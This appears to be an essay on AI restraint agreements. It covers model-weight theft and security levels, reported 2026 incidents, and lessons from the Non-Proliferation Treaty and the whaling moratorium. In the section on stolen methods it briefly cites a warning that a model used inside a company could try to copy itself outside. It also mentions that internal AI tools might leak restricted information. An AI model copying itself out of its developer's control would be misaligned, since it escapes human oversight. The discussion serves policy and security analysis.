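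Most discussions of weight theft use a scale from a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and defined a security level for each. They also identified 38 distinct ways to attack and estimated which attackers could use each one, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

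| Level | Whom the defences should probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations, which the top states can run over 100 times a year |
| 5 | The most capable states in the handful of operations they care about most |

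Even level 5 isn't a guarantee. RAND's definition requires only that someone could plausibly claim the system would defeat most such operations.

The lower levels consist mainly of good practice, such as encrypting disks and keeping weights on servers instead of laptops. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, noted that some weights were still on researchers' own machines at the time. Higher levels rely on restricting access to the weights, watching for insider threats, checking where hardware comes from, and eventually cutting the most sensitive systems off from outside networks.

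The large size of model weights helps defenders. If a company limits data leaving its servers to 1 megabyte per second, copying 2 terabytes of weights takes 23 days, and somebody may notice the theft in that time.

### What the companies claim and what reviewers found

Anthropic first activated its AI Safety Level 3 protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). Despite the similar name, this standard is on a different scale from RAND's level 3, one that also covers misuse by customers.

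*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the list of attackers that the standard is meant to stop, which includes criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and employees. The list includes state-sponsored programmes only if they use broad, untargeted methods, so the standard would not cover a state that designed a new attack specifically for Anthropic.

In August 2026 Anthropic repeated that its protections do not cover sophisticated insiders or states with novel attacks. It added that no frontier developer was currently protected against these threats, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the company's 186-page document. Anthropic listed ten security controls, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to weights. It redacted caveats on six of them, so outsiders can't tell how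 well those six work.

Reviewers have reached a similar or slightly more pessimistic conclusion. On 4 December 2026, EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* relayed a *Financial Times* story that security reviewers had placed both companies at or just below level three on a five-level scale. If this is RAND's scale, a cybercrime syndicate or a disgruntled employee might succeed in stealing model weights, and a leading state probably would if it tried hard enough.

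Other developers may be easier targets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that some companies had committed to protecting weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others had made no public commitment.

Several groups want much stronger protection. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that Anthropic now recommends RAND's level 4 to the industry, with safeguards against insiders, including the chief executive. A first revision of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) came out in May, and IFP, a Washington think tank, has proposed a rapid national effort to reach level 5. No company is known to have reached either level.

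### What intruders have reached so far

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. However, weights have leaked after developers gave them to outsiders. In March 2023, Meta's first Llama model appeared on public file-sharing sites about a week after the company began giving it to approved researchers. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a model that the customer had early access to.

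The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened. Thieves copy the weights rather than remove them, so the owner may never notice. A company that does notice may prefer to keep quiet.

The evidence that people steal technical secrets is firmer. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. He had copied thousands of pages while working with companies in China. The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered an internal OpenAI discussion forum the year before and taken details about the design of the company's technology, but had not reached the systems where it builds its models.

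Three incidents in 2026 exposed other things, but no weights as far as anyone has said publicly.

In April, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key to several of its models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. According to the blogger's summary of the August risk report, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody got the weights. Cancelling the key ended the contractors' access, but it would not have stopped someone with the weights from using the model indefinitely.

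On 30 September OpenAI found a recording device behind a television in one of its conference rooms, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, on 9 October. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. It did not say what the device might have recorded.

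CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that prosecutors allege the engineer was in contact with the Saudi royal family and that a Saudi military official bought his wife's plane tickets. His lawyer replied that the official was the wife's brother-in-law, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese news report. The engineer pleaded not guilty to a single charge of intercepting oral communications, which doesn't accuse him of working for a government. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) gives the trial date as 20 January.

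**An intrusion at Anthropic.** In October the security start-up Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours through flaws in other companies' software (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages, according to the Peruvian news report *EEUU* (Crónica Viva, 2026). Anthropic said that the exposed information concerned only IT, sales and human resources, and that its weights, source code and users' conversations were safe. It had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications.

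The Anthropic case suggests that the company kept its weights separate from its office systems. But meeting transcripts, messages and conversations in an executive meeting room might contain a company's research methods.

### Are stolen methods worse than stolen weights?

RAND's second report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), covers algorithmic insights, its term for techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. It draws on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts and identifies 44 ways in which such insights could leak. The experts worried most about people, including employees who give something away in a casual conversation or a conference talk.

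Weights are large, and a company can keep them on a few guarded servers, but an insight may be only a few sentences long and exists in code, documents, messages and researchers' heads. Some of the most valuable insights are also among the simplest to pass on.

The RAND team argues that some insights are worth more than any single model because they help a thief build many models. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had stolen this method before publication could have made every later model they built much more useful, though the theft alone would not have given them a model to run.

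At the efficiency trend used in the earlier examples, a full year of unpublished improvements would cut the 350,000 chips needed for a frontier training run to about 124,000. The thief would have the same saving on its next model, but it would shrink as others discovered or published the same methods. The RAND team notes that some insights give an advantage for only a few weeks.

Whether the theft of weights or of methods is worse depends on the thief. Methods are useless without the chips, data and engineers to apply them, although a thief without these could sell the methods to somebody better equipped. China would probably gain more from methods than from weights in the long run, because it has large developers that are short of chips. A criminal group, or a state with a few thousand chips, would gain much more from weights.

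The difference between stealing a model and stealing the methods behind it is also shrinking, because leading models can now do part of the research. A thief with enough chips could use a stolen model to try to rediscover those methods. The RAND team warns that a company's internal AI tools might reveal restricted information to unauthorized staff. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter essay, adds that a model used inside a company could try to copy itself outside it.

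### Would a shortage of chips make theft tolerable?

Weight theft arguably matters little as long as the thief is short of chips. A country with a hundredth of America's compute could run only about a hundredth as many copies of the same model. It would discover less, produce less and soon fall behind again. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 fictional scenario by the AI Futures Project, Chinese spies steal the weights of the leading American model, but China has too few chips to take the lead.

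This is a good argument about a race in which the leaders keep going. The number of copies would greatly affect economic output and research.

It works less well for harm that requires only a few copies of the model. The 160 agents in the first row of the table could keep a hacking campaign running around the clock, and a thief seeking help with a biological weapon would need even fewer.

The argument is weaker still under a halt. Members might own a hundred times as many chips as the thief, but they would have agreed not to use them to make models more capable. A thief that put all of its 20,000 chips into capability research would therefore do more of it than the members. Chip scarcity would slow the thief, and members might have months or years to find it and respond, but scarcity alone would not stop it from moving ahead of them.

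### How theft would affect a restraint agreement

While the frontier is advancing, stolen weights lose value quickly, because a thief could probably download an equally good open-weight model within several months. If the members halt, the stolen model stays at the frontier until the halt ends or someone outside the agreement builds a better one. If the members pace development instead, the stolen weights still lose value, but more slowly than they would without an agreement.

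Stealing model weights also lets an outsider catch up at once. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that such theft could erase years of technological advantage and make races worse. China would gain less than that, because its best developers are probably several months behind. The estimate is about right for France or the UAE, which might otherwise need a couple of years to reach a frozen frontier. A slowdown that relies on outsiders needing time to catch up therefore also relies on its members keeping their weights secure.

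The number of frontier companies matters here too, because a thief needs to succeed against only one of them. Suppose each company has a 5% chance of losing its weights in any year, and the thefts are independent. The chance of at least one theft in a year is 5% with one company, 19% with four and 30% with seven. Over a three-year halt with four companies, it is 46%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why members have a reason to want fewer copies of frontier weights in fewer places, even if every company holding them keeps the agreement.

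Some measures that would strengthen an agreement could also make theft more likely. Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as developers check customers more carefully and make distillation harder, because the other ways of getting a model's abilities become more difficult. Members that cut outsiders off during a halt would close those other ways all at once. Inspectors would also add to the risk, since each additional person with inside access is someone a spy could recruit or fool.

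Poor security could help by making racing less attractive, because a state gains little from being first if its rival will have a copy of the model within weeks. Similarly, in Gan's case, laboratories that share every finding immediately have no reason to hurry. But the risk of theft discourages racing only if the leaders expect their models to be stolen, and companies that expect this may spend more on security instead of slowing down.

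A pause could also give companies time to improve their defences. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that in late November 2026 Anthropic said it would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to make sure it met safety standards. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying the company could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

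A company could fix known weaknesses in six weeks, but it would need far longer to become secure against leading states. The RAND team expects that the isolated buildings needed to protect insights at level 5 could take years to construct and approve, and that companies might need the government's help with the strictest measures. Researchers would have to work only in approved places and accept limits on travel, which would be hard to persuade them to do while companies are competing to hire them. A longer slowdown would make these burdens easier to bear. It would also slow two of the trends that worry Anthropic, the spread of weights to new data centres and the improvement of the AI tools that attackers use.

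A company that starts strengthening its security only once an agreement is in force would be vulnerable during the first years of a halt, when a stolen model would stay useful the longest. Members would therefore do better to strengthen their security before the halt.

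## How did the Non-Proliferation Treaty survive states that never signed?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has lasted for more than fifty years without India, Israel or Pakistan, all of which have nuclear weapons. It survived largely because there were few holdouts and their weapons mainly threatened their neighbours. Countries that sold nuclear technology also made it hard for most others to stay out. Chip suppliers could do the same for an AI agreement, but a holdout's AI might threaten everyone.

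### What members agreed to

The treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear facilities. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear-armed members promise to pursue disarmament.

The treaty, as printed in East Germany's law gazette (*Gesetzblatt Teil I Nr. 9*, 1969), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualify. Any other country has to join as a non-nuclear state and give up any nuclear weapons it has. The fixed date stopped countries from gaining official nuclear status by rushing to test a bomb, but it also made joining much less attractive to countries that built one later.

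The treaty also had a minimum participation clause, which brought it into force once the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other states had ratified it. The clause did not name France, China or India, so none of them could block the treaty by refusing to join. France and China stayed out until 1992.

The treaty now has 191 members, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). That count includes North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. Besides the three nuclear holdouts, the only UN member outside the treaty is South Sudan, which became independent in 2011 and has no nuclear weapons programme.

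### India, Pakistan and Israel

India objected that the treaty was unfair. *NPT and Security Assurances* (Husain, 1968), an internal Indian government note, lists India's public complaints: the draft let the nuclear powers keep building weapons, had no meaningful link to disarmament, would hamper peaceful nuclear energy, and imposed inspections only on countries without the bomb. That year, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi told parliament that India did not propose to make nuclear weapons, according to a later debate in the upper house (Rajya Sabha, 1995). India tested a nuclear device in 1974, calling it a "peaceful nuclear explosion", and openly tested weapons in 1998.

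Fairer terms might not have persuaded India to join the treaty. China had defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear bomb two years later. *NPT@50*, an archival study from the Indian defence institute IDSA, argues that India used idealistic language to pursue its national interests, and that China's tests had led many Indians to demand a bomb. India now says there is "no question" of joining as a non-nuclear state, according to domain-b's *Joining nuclear ban treaty out of question, India reiterates at UN meet*.

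Pakistan said for decades that it would sign the treaty if India did. It began its weapons programme in 1972, after losing a war with India, and tested its first bombs about two weeks after India's 1998 tests. The United States cut off most aid to Pakistan in 1990 because of the programme. In January 2026 India had an estimated 190 warheads and Pakistan 170, according to Vision IAS's *Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) Yearbook 2026 Released* (2026).

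Israel probably built its first nuclear weapons around 1967. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) notes that it still doesn't publicly acknowledge having any. Israel says only that it will not be the first to introduce them to the Middle East. It suffered less for staying out of the treaty than the other two did, because the United States stopped pressing it to sign after a private understanding in 1969. But it lost the chance to buy American reactors. The United States offered to sell it some in 1974, then asked for inspections of all its nuclear facilities. Israel backed away, perhaps to protect the reactor at Dimona that it used for its weapons, as O'Mahoney recounts in *The smiling Buddha effect* (2020).

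### Why are there nine nuclear states and not 25?

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, Kennedy (1963) said in *The President's News Conference* that he feared there would be ten by 1970. He thought a president in the 1970s might face a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had them. Today nine do. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, so this was more a warning about what might happen without one than a forecast. The warning was reasonable, since more than 30 states have at some point explored building a bomb.

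Scholars disagree about how much the treaty has limited proliferation. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, covers 13 statistical studies. Six linked the treaty to less proliferation, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The effect is hard to measure mainly because countries choose whether to join. If the ones that sign are those that never wanted a bomb, members will have fewer bombs even if the treaty has no effect.

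Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in 2016 by comparing members with non-members that had seemed about equally likely to ratify. They estimated that a non-member had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, and a member 1.14%. If those chances stayed the same for ten years, about half of the non-members would pursue a bomb, compared with 11% of the members. This is the best statistical evidence that the treaty works. But governments that want a bomb usually hide that intention, so the two groups may differ in ways that the researchers couldn't measure.

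Inspections are a more direct reason to think the treaty helps. No country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* Iraq, a treaty member, came close. It may have been less than a year from its first test when the 1991 Gulf War exposed its secret programme. The IAEA then tightened its rules, and inspectors now look for hidden facilities as well as checking declared ones.

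Alliances are the main rival explanation, because a country under American protection has less need for its own bomb. Bleek and Lorber (2013), in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, found that security guarantees significantly reduce the tendency to seek nuclear weapons. Alexander Lanoszka's case studies, summarised in the University of Waterloo's *Book launch — Atomic Assurance*, suggest that alliances matter less than most people think, and that it is easier to keep an ally from starting a programme than to stop one already under way. *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire* argues that guarantees can even have the opposite effect, because allies may arm themselves for fear that their protector will drag them into a nuclear war.

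Technical difficulty probably explains less than it once did. CSIS notes that dozens of countries now have the money, scientists and technology to build a bomb. Part of the remaining difficulty comes from the treaty, whose members restrict what they sell. Pakistan got round these restrictions with the help of centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan took from the Netherlands. Nobody has worked out how much each of the three explanations contributed, partly because they reinforced one another.

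### How India's test brought other states in

India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The test could have ruined the treaty, which had been in force for only four years. Italy, Japan and South Korea had signed but not ratified it, and in Italy and Japan the test strengthened the people who wanted to keep the option of building nuclear weapons. Yet all three ratified within about two years. O'Mahoney used declassified documents to find out why.

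Before the test, the United States had made little effort to get other countries to ratify. President Nixon had ordered that there be "no arm twisting". His adviser Henry Kissinger had even told Japan secretly that the United States did not want it to ratify, so that China would remain unsure of Japan's intentions. The test changed American policy, and Canada's even more:

- **Italy** wanted Canadian uranium for its power stations. In March 1975 Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, said in Rome that Canada would consider the request only after Italy had ratified. The United States hinted that loans for new reactors also depended on it. Italy looked for a way to keep its fuel supply without joining, but its partners refused, and it ratified that May.
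- **South Korea** wanted a Canadian reactor, and Canada made the sale conditional on ratification. South Korea ratified in 1975. Many scholars credit American pressure for this, but O'Mahoney concludes that the Canadian threat was decisive.
- **Japan** feared for its supply of nuclear fuel, and ratified in June 1976.

The Japanese case also shows how selling to outsiders can weaken a treaty. When the United States offered reactors to Egypt and Israel, neither of which had ratified, Japanese opponents of the treaty argued that Japan could also get fuel without joining. The American demand for full inspections largely answered this argument. Members of an AI agreement could create the same problem by selling chips to holdouts on the terms they offer each other.

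India's test also led the main exporters, including the Soviet Union, to form what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They began meeting in London in 1975 to agree on common rules for nuclear exports, and the group now has 48 member states. In 1992 it agreed to sell reactors and fuel to non-nuclear states only if they let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear facilities. The treaty does not recognise India as a nuclear power, so the rule applied to India, which refused to open its military sites.

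### Did India's waiver reward holding out?

In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from this rule at the request of the United States. India agreed to separate its civilian and military facilities, to put 14 of its 22 existing and planned power reactors under inspection, and to continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests. India kept its weapons and did not have to join the treaty.

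This looks like a reward, because Italy and Japan had given up the option of a bomb partly to secure nuclear fuel, and India now had both a bomb and the fuel. Importing uranium for its power stations also left India with more of its own uranium for weapons. China later supplied more reactors to Pakistan, despite the group's rules.

But India had waited 34 years since its first test, and by 2008 it was so short of uranium that it was running its reactors well below capacity. Few governments would accept that in the hope of a similar deal. India got its waiver largely because it was a huge market and the United States wanted it as a partner against China. Pakistan asked for the same treatment and did not get it. No member has left the treaty since India's waiver.

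The waiver therefore rewarded a holdout that was too important to exclude forever, which is also the kind of holdout that matters most for AI. The long delay was a large part of India's punishment, and an AI agreement meant to last only a few years could not impose a delay that long. If a holdout expected a waiver after two years, the threat of losing its chip supply might not persuade it to join.

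### Why some states joined late

South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them, and joined the treaty in 1991. By then Cuban troops had left Angola, the Soviet threat had faded, and the government wanted to end the country's isolation. It was also negotiating the end of apartheid, and some historians think it did not want to leave the bombs to its successors.

Argentina once dismissed the treaty as "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50*. Argentina and Brazil ran rival nuclear programmes under military governments. After civilians took power in the 1980s, the two countries began visiting each other's facilities, and in 1991 they created a joint inspection agency. Argentina joined the treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, partly to get easier access to foreign technology.

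All three had largely lost their reasons for wanting a bomb before they joined, which supports the sceptics' view that the treaty attracts countries that have already decided against nuclear weapons. But joining also gave them a way to prove that decision to others, which they could use only because the treaty was still open to them decades later.

### The 2026 review conference

Members normally meet every five years to review the treaty. The latest conference ended on 22 May 2026, the third in a row without an agreed outcome. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the United States insisted on a statement that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the final draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks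 even further away* (2026) adds that Russia, China and Iran then blocked even an agreement on improving the review process.

The members' legal obligations remain in force, and the next conference is due in 2031. But the dispute shows that holdouts can still damage the treaty. Israel, a nuclear-armed holdout, helped to bomb facilities under IAEA inspection in Iran, a member without nuclear weapons. Other members may conclude that the treaty does little to protect them. The 2015 conference also failed over the Middle East, after the United States blocked a plan for talks on a zone free of weapons of mass destruction, which would require Israel to disarm.

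### What carries over to AI

Many steps in the AI supply chain have even fewer suppliers than nuclear technology does, so chip exporters could pressure undecided states as Canada pressured Italy. This would work best on countries that depend on imports, such as the UAE. It would work less well on China, whose position is closer to India's because it has its own industry and a market that exporters want.

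Security guarantees could also help. Japan ratified the NPT after the United States reaffirmed that it would defend the country. American allies might similarly give up on building frontier AI if they could rely on the United States for protection and access to its models. The sudden suspension of foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 made a promise of access harder to believe.

An AI halt would probably face the same complaint of unfairness as the NPT, because the leading companies would keep the best models while everyone else promised not to build their own. Belfield expects this objection to any similar agreement that limits chips.

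The comparison with AI is weakest on how much harm a single holdout can do. Nuclear restraint is useful even when incomplete. Nine nuclear states form 36 pairs that could fight a nuclear war, whereas 25 would form 300. Most of these pairs are not enemies, but each country that goes without a bomb still removes some possible nuclear wars. Argentina and Brazil are safer without each other's bombs, whatever India and Pakistan do. A holdout's weapons programme can still spread danger beyond its region, as when the network run by Pakistan's A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But a superintelligence that nobody controlled could harm every country at once, wherever it was built, and other countries' restraint would do little to protect them.

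The NPT also never required the strongest countries to fall behind a holdout. Russia and the United States together have about 83% of the world's usable warheads, according to SIPRI, so they could tolerate India's arsenal without losing their lead. Under an AI halt, a holdout could take the lead with a single model better than the members' models. Members that expected this would have a much stronger reason to abandon the agreement than the nuclear powers had after India's nuclear tests in 1974 and 1998.

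How much this difference matters depends on what the holdout builds. A model that made the holdout somewhat better at cyberattacks would be closer to a regional nuclear arsenal, and an agreement among the other countries could still be worth keeping.

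## What did objecting states do to the whaling moratorium?

Norway, Iceland and Japan still hunt whales commercially, despite a worldwide moratorium that began in 1986. Together they now kill fewer than a thousand whales a year, compared with a world catch of roughly 15,000 in 1980, so restraint by the other countries has been worthwhile. But the holdouts' catches have stayed small partly because few people want to eat whale meat, and an AI agreement could not rely on similarly weak demand.

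### A ban with an exit

The International Whaling Commission sets catch limits under a 1946 treaty. Any country can join, whether or not it hunts whales, and changing the limits requires three-quarters of the votes cast. On 23 July 1982 the members voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to stop all commercial whaling from 1986. According to EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect*, eight countries had whaling industries at the time: Japan, the Soviet Union, Norway, Iceland, South Korea, Peru, Brazil and Spain. All but Spain voted against the proposal. If two of the 25 supporters had also voted against it, it would have failed.

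Countries that had nothing to lose could therefore outvote those that did. But the treaty exempts a member from any decision it objects to within 90 days, as Greenpeace's *International Whaling Commission* explains. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected, although Peru soon withdrew its objection. Iceland, South Korea and Brazil had voted against the moratorium but did not object, so it bound them.

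The three-quarters rule now protects the moratorium from repeal. In 2006 members voted 33 to 32 for a resolution calling the moratorium no longer necessary, but that was far short of the three-quarters majority needed to lift it. In 2018 a Japanese proposal to allow some commercial whaling lost by 41 votes to 27.

### How countries kept hunting

**Norway** has never withdrawn its objection. Under American pressure, it stopped commercial whaling after the 1987 season, but it killed a few dozen whales for research in some of the following years. When the Commission upheld the moratorium in 1993, Norway announced within hours that it would set its own quota. Fourteen members, including the United States, had already expressed "profound regret" at its plans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan, Norway Fret as Whaling Ban Holds*. Norway has hunted minke whales every year since 1993.

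**Japan** withdrew its objection in the late 1980s and switched to a different exemption. The treaty lets each government issue permits to kill whales for scientific research without the Commission's approval, and the meat can be sold. In the 1987/88 season Japan killed 273 Antarctic minke whales under such permits. By 2005 it was killing more than 1,200 whales a year under its research programmes. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that the Antarctic programme was not for scientific purposes. Japan stopped Antarctic whaling for one season, then resumed it under a new programme.

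In 2019 Japan left the Commission and resumed commercial whaling. Its catch fell from 640 whales in 2018 to 307 in 2020 because it stopped hunting in the Antarctic and kept to its own waters. The research exemption had let Japan kill more whales as a member than it killed after leaving. An AI halt that exempted safety research could have the same weakness if each member decided for itself which training runs counted as research.

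**Iceland** also used research permits until 1989. It left the Commission in 1992 but did no whaling during its ten years outside. One likely reason is that Japan, the main customer for whale meat, did not accept imports from non-members. Iceland rejoined in 2002 with a formal reservation to the moratorium. In the reservation, held in the Dutch government's treaty database, Iceland promised not to allow commercial whaling before 2006, or after that while the Commission was making progress on rules for managing future hunts. Sweden objected to the reservation. Iceland resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

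**Canada** left in 1982, ten years after it ended commercial whaling. Its Inuit communities have since killed at most four bowhead whales a year.

The Soviet Union had the largest catch of any objector in 1986, but stopped commercial whaling the following year. Russia has kept the Soviet objection, so it could legally resume whaling, but has not.

### When American threats worked

The United States pressured whaling countries under two laws. Both start with "certification", a formal finding by the commerce secretary that a country is undermining a conservation agreement. Under the Pelly Amendment of 1971, the president may then ban imports of the country's fish and, since 1992, of any of its products. The Packwood-Magnuson Amendment of 1979 was harsher because it required the government to cut the country's fishing quota in American waters by at least half.

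Non-members were a serious problem in the 1970s. Chile, Peru and South Korea hunted outside the Commission's limits, and so did pirate ships such as the *Sierra*, which changed flags and sold its meat to Japan. The United States certified the three countries in 1978 but didn't need to ban imports from them, because all three had joined the Commission by the end of 1979. The Commission also asked its members to stop buying whale products from non-members, and Japan agreed, which removed the pirates' main market.

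The threat worked again on Japan, whose fishing fleet earned far more in Alaskan waters than its whalers earned worldwide. In 1984 Japan agreed to withdraw its objection to the moratorium if the United States did not certify Japan. Conservation groups sued, arguing that the law required a penalty, but the Supreme Court upheld the deal 5–4 in 1986. IWMC, a group that supports whaling, also attributes Japan's withdrawal to political deals with the United States rather than a change of mind about the science.

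But American boats were already taking over the Alaskan fishery. When the United States certified Japan in 1988 over its research whaling, Japan had almost no fishing quota left to lose. The Soviet Union's quota was already small when the United States halved it in 1985, so the penalty was probably only one of its reasons for giving up commercial whaling. Its whaling fleet was also old and expensive to run.

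Later presidents had only the Pelly Amendment, and they never used it to ban imports over whaling. The United States certified Norway under it in 1993, Canada in 1996 after Inuit hunters killed two bowheads, and Iceland several times from 2004. All three are American allies, and none stopped whaling. A campaigner quoted by The Local complained in 2016 that she saw no diplomatic measures against Norway.

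The threats worked when the United States was able and willing to withhold something the other country valued more than whaling. Chip exports could give it similar power over many AI holdouts. But Japan's experience suggests that this power can run out, and China is already turning down some of the chips it is offered.

### Catches since 1986

The first three columns below come from the International Whaling Commission's catch records, which include whales that hunters killed but failed to land. Each year includes the Antarctic season that began at the end of that year.

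| Country | 1986 | 1992 | 2005 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, later Russia | 3,197 | 0 | 126 | 124 (2022) |
| Japan | 2,769 | 330 | 1,243 | about 290 (2023) |
| Norway | 379 | 95 | 639 | 418 (2026) |
| Iceland | 116 | 0 | 39 | 93 (2026) |
| South Korea | 69 | 0 | 3 | 5 (2022) |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 (2022) |
| All others | 197 | 196 | 268 | 259 (2022) |
| **World** | **6,727** | **621** | **2,319** | **1,390 (2022)** |

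Indigenous communities in Greenland and Alaska hunted most of the "others" for food, which the moratorium allows. Russia's catch since 1987 was also indigenous hunting for food. The Japanese figure for 2023 is an estimate based on Statista, which reports that non-members killed 294 whales that year, at most a handful of them by Canada.

Japan and South Korea had already cut their catches by 1986. Japan killed 828 whales in the North Pacific that year, down from 1,728 in an earlier season recorded in International Whaling Statistics. South Korea killed 761 whales in that earlier season.

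### Was it the moratorium or the market?

About three-quarters of the decline in whaling since the early 1960s came before members voted for the moratorium. Whalers killed more than 60,000 whales a year in the early 1960s and roughly 15,000 in 1980. They were running out of whales, the Commission was tightening its limits, and manufacturers had found cheaper substitutes for whale oil.

The moratorium and the American threats behind it probably explain most of the next drop, from 6,727 whales in 1986 to 621 in 1992. Japan's Antarctic catch fell by 86% in a single season, too fast to be explained by a change in what people eat. But the drop from 1986 to 1992 is only about a tenth of the decline since the early 1960s. Attributing the whole fall since 1980 to the moratorium would raise its share to a quarter at most.

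Falling demand better explains why catches have stayed low. Norway provides the clearest evidence because it sets its own limits. In 2026 its whalers killed 418 minke whales, about a quarter of their quota of 1,641, according to the Czech news report *Norští rybáři ulovili za letošní sezonu 418 plejtváků malých* (ČTK, 2026). Something other than the law was therefore limiting the catch. Few Norwegian fishermen still hunt whales.

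People in Japan ate more than 200,000 tonnes of whale meat a year in the early 1960s. Sales are now a little over 1,000 tonnes, according to 宦 (2026), *高谈海洋“生态”的日本，为何跟鲸鱼过不去？*. This hostile commentary in China's *People's Daily* also accuses the Japanese government of keeping the industry alive with subsidies. When Japan's new whaling ship called at the port of Hakata in August 2026, its owner said it hoped to encourage more local people to eat whale meat (Fukuoka Now, *Whaling Mother Ship Makes Hakata Port Debut*, 2026).

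Iceland's whalers come closer to their limit. They caught 93 fin whales in 2026 against an official quota of 150. According to Skessuhorn's *Hvalveiðum sumarsins er lokið* (2026), 34 of the 150 had to come from waters too far from the whaling station to be practical, so the real quota was 116. Bad weather also kept the boats in port for 25 days. But the country's only active whaling company had not hunted in 2024 or 2025, and it blamed weak prices in Japan for skipping the 2025 season.

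The two explanations are hard to separate completely. The moratorium itself must have weakened demand, because it kept whale meat off the market for years while people got used to other food. An international ban on trade in whale products also closed most export markets. Without the moratorium, more countries might have kept their fleets and customers.

Iceland may ban whaling before market conditions end it. The government, which has a majority in parliament, plans to submit a bill for a permanent ban in February 2027, according to Reuters' *Iceland to Push Whaling Ban, Leaving Norway and Japan Isolated* (2026). A poll cited in Gronholt-Pedersen's *Iceland's Last Whaling Company Shrugs Off Threat Of Permanent Ban* (2026) found that 41% of Icelanders opposed whaling and a third supported it. The chief executive of Iceland's last whaling company expects it to survive because earlier bills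 failed.

### Did the whales recover?

Some whale populations have recovered. The humpbacks that breed off Brazil fell to a few hundred in the 1950s and now number about 25,000, close to their original population. Fin whales are still vulnerable worldwide, but the International Union for Conservation of Nature lists them as of "least concern" in the North Atlantic, where Iceland hunts them. Antarctic blue whales have also increased, but only to a few percent of their original number at most.

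The Environmental Investigation Agency (2024), a campaign group, credits the moratorium with preventing the extinction of several species. This is probably an overstatement, because the Commission had already banned the hunting of humpbacks and blue whales by 1966. The moratorium helped these species mainly by keeping the ban in place as they recovered. It more directly helped species that whalers were still hunting in large numbers, such as minke and sperm whales.

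The same group estimates that Japan, Norway and Iceland killed over 44,000 whales between 1986 and August 2024. Secret cheating did much more damage than this open whaling. Between the late 1940s and the 1970s, Soviet fleets killed roughly 180,000 more whales than the Soviet Union reported, while it was a member of the Commission and officially accepted the limits. The Commission had no international observers on the ships until 1972.

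### Whaling, nuclear weapons and AI

The whaling moratorium and the Non-Proliferation Treaty both survived a few determined holdouts, but they handled them differently:

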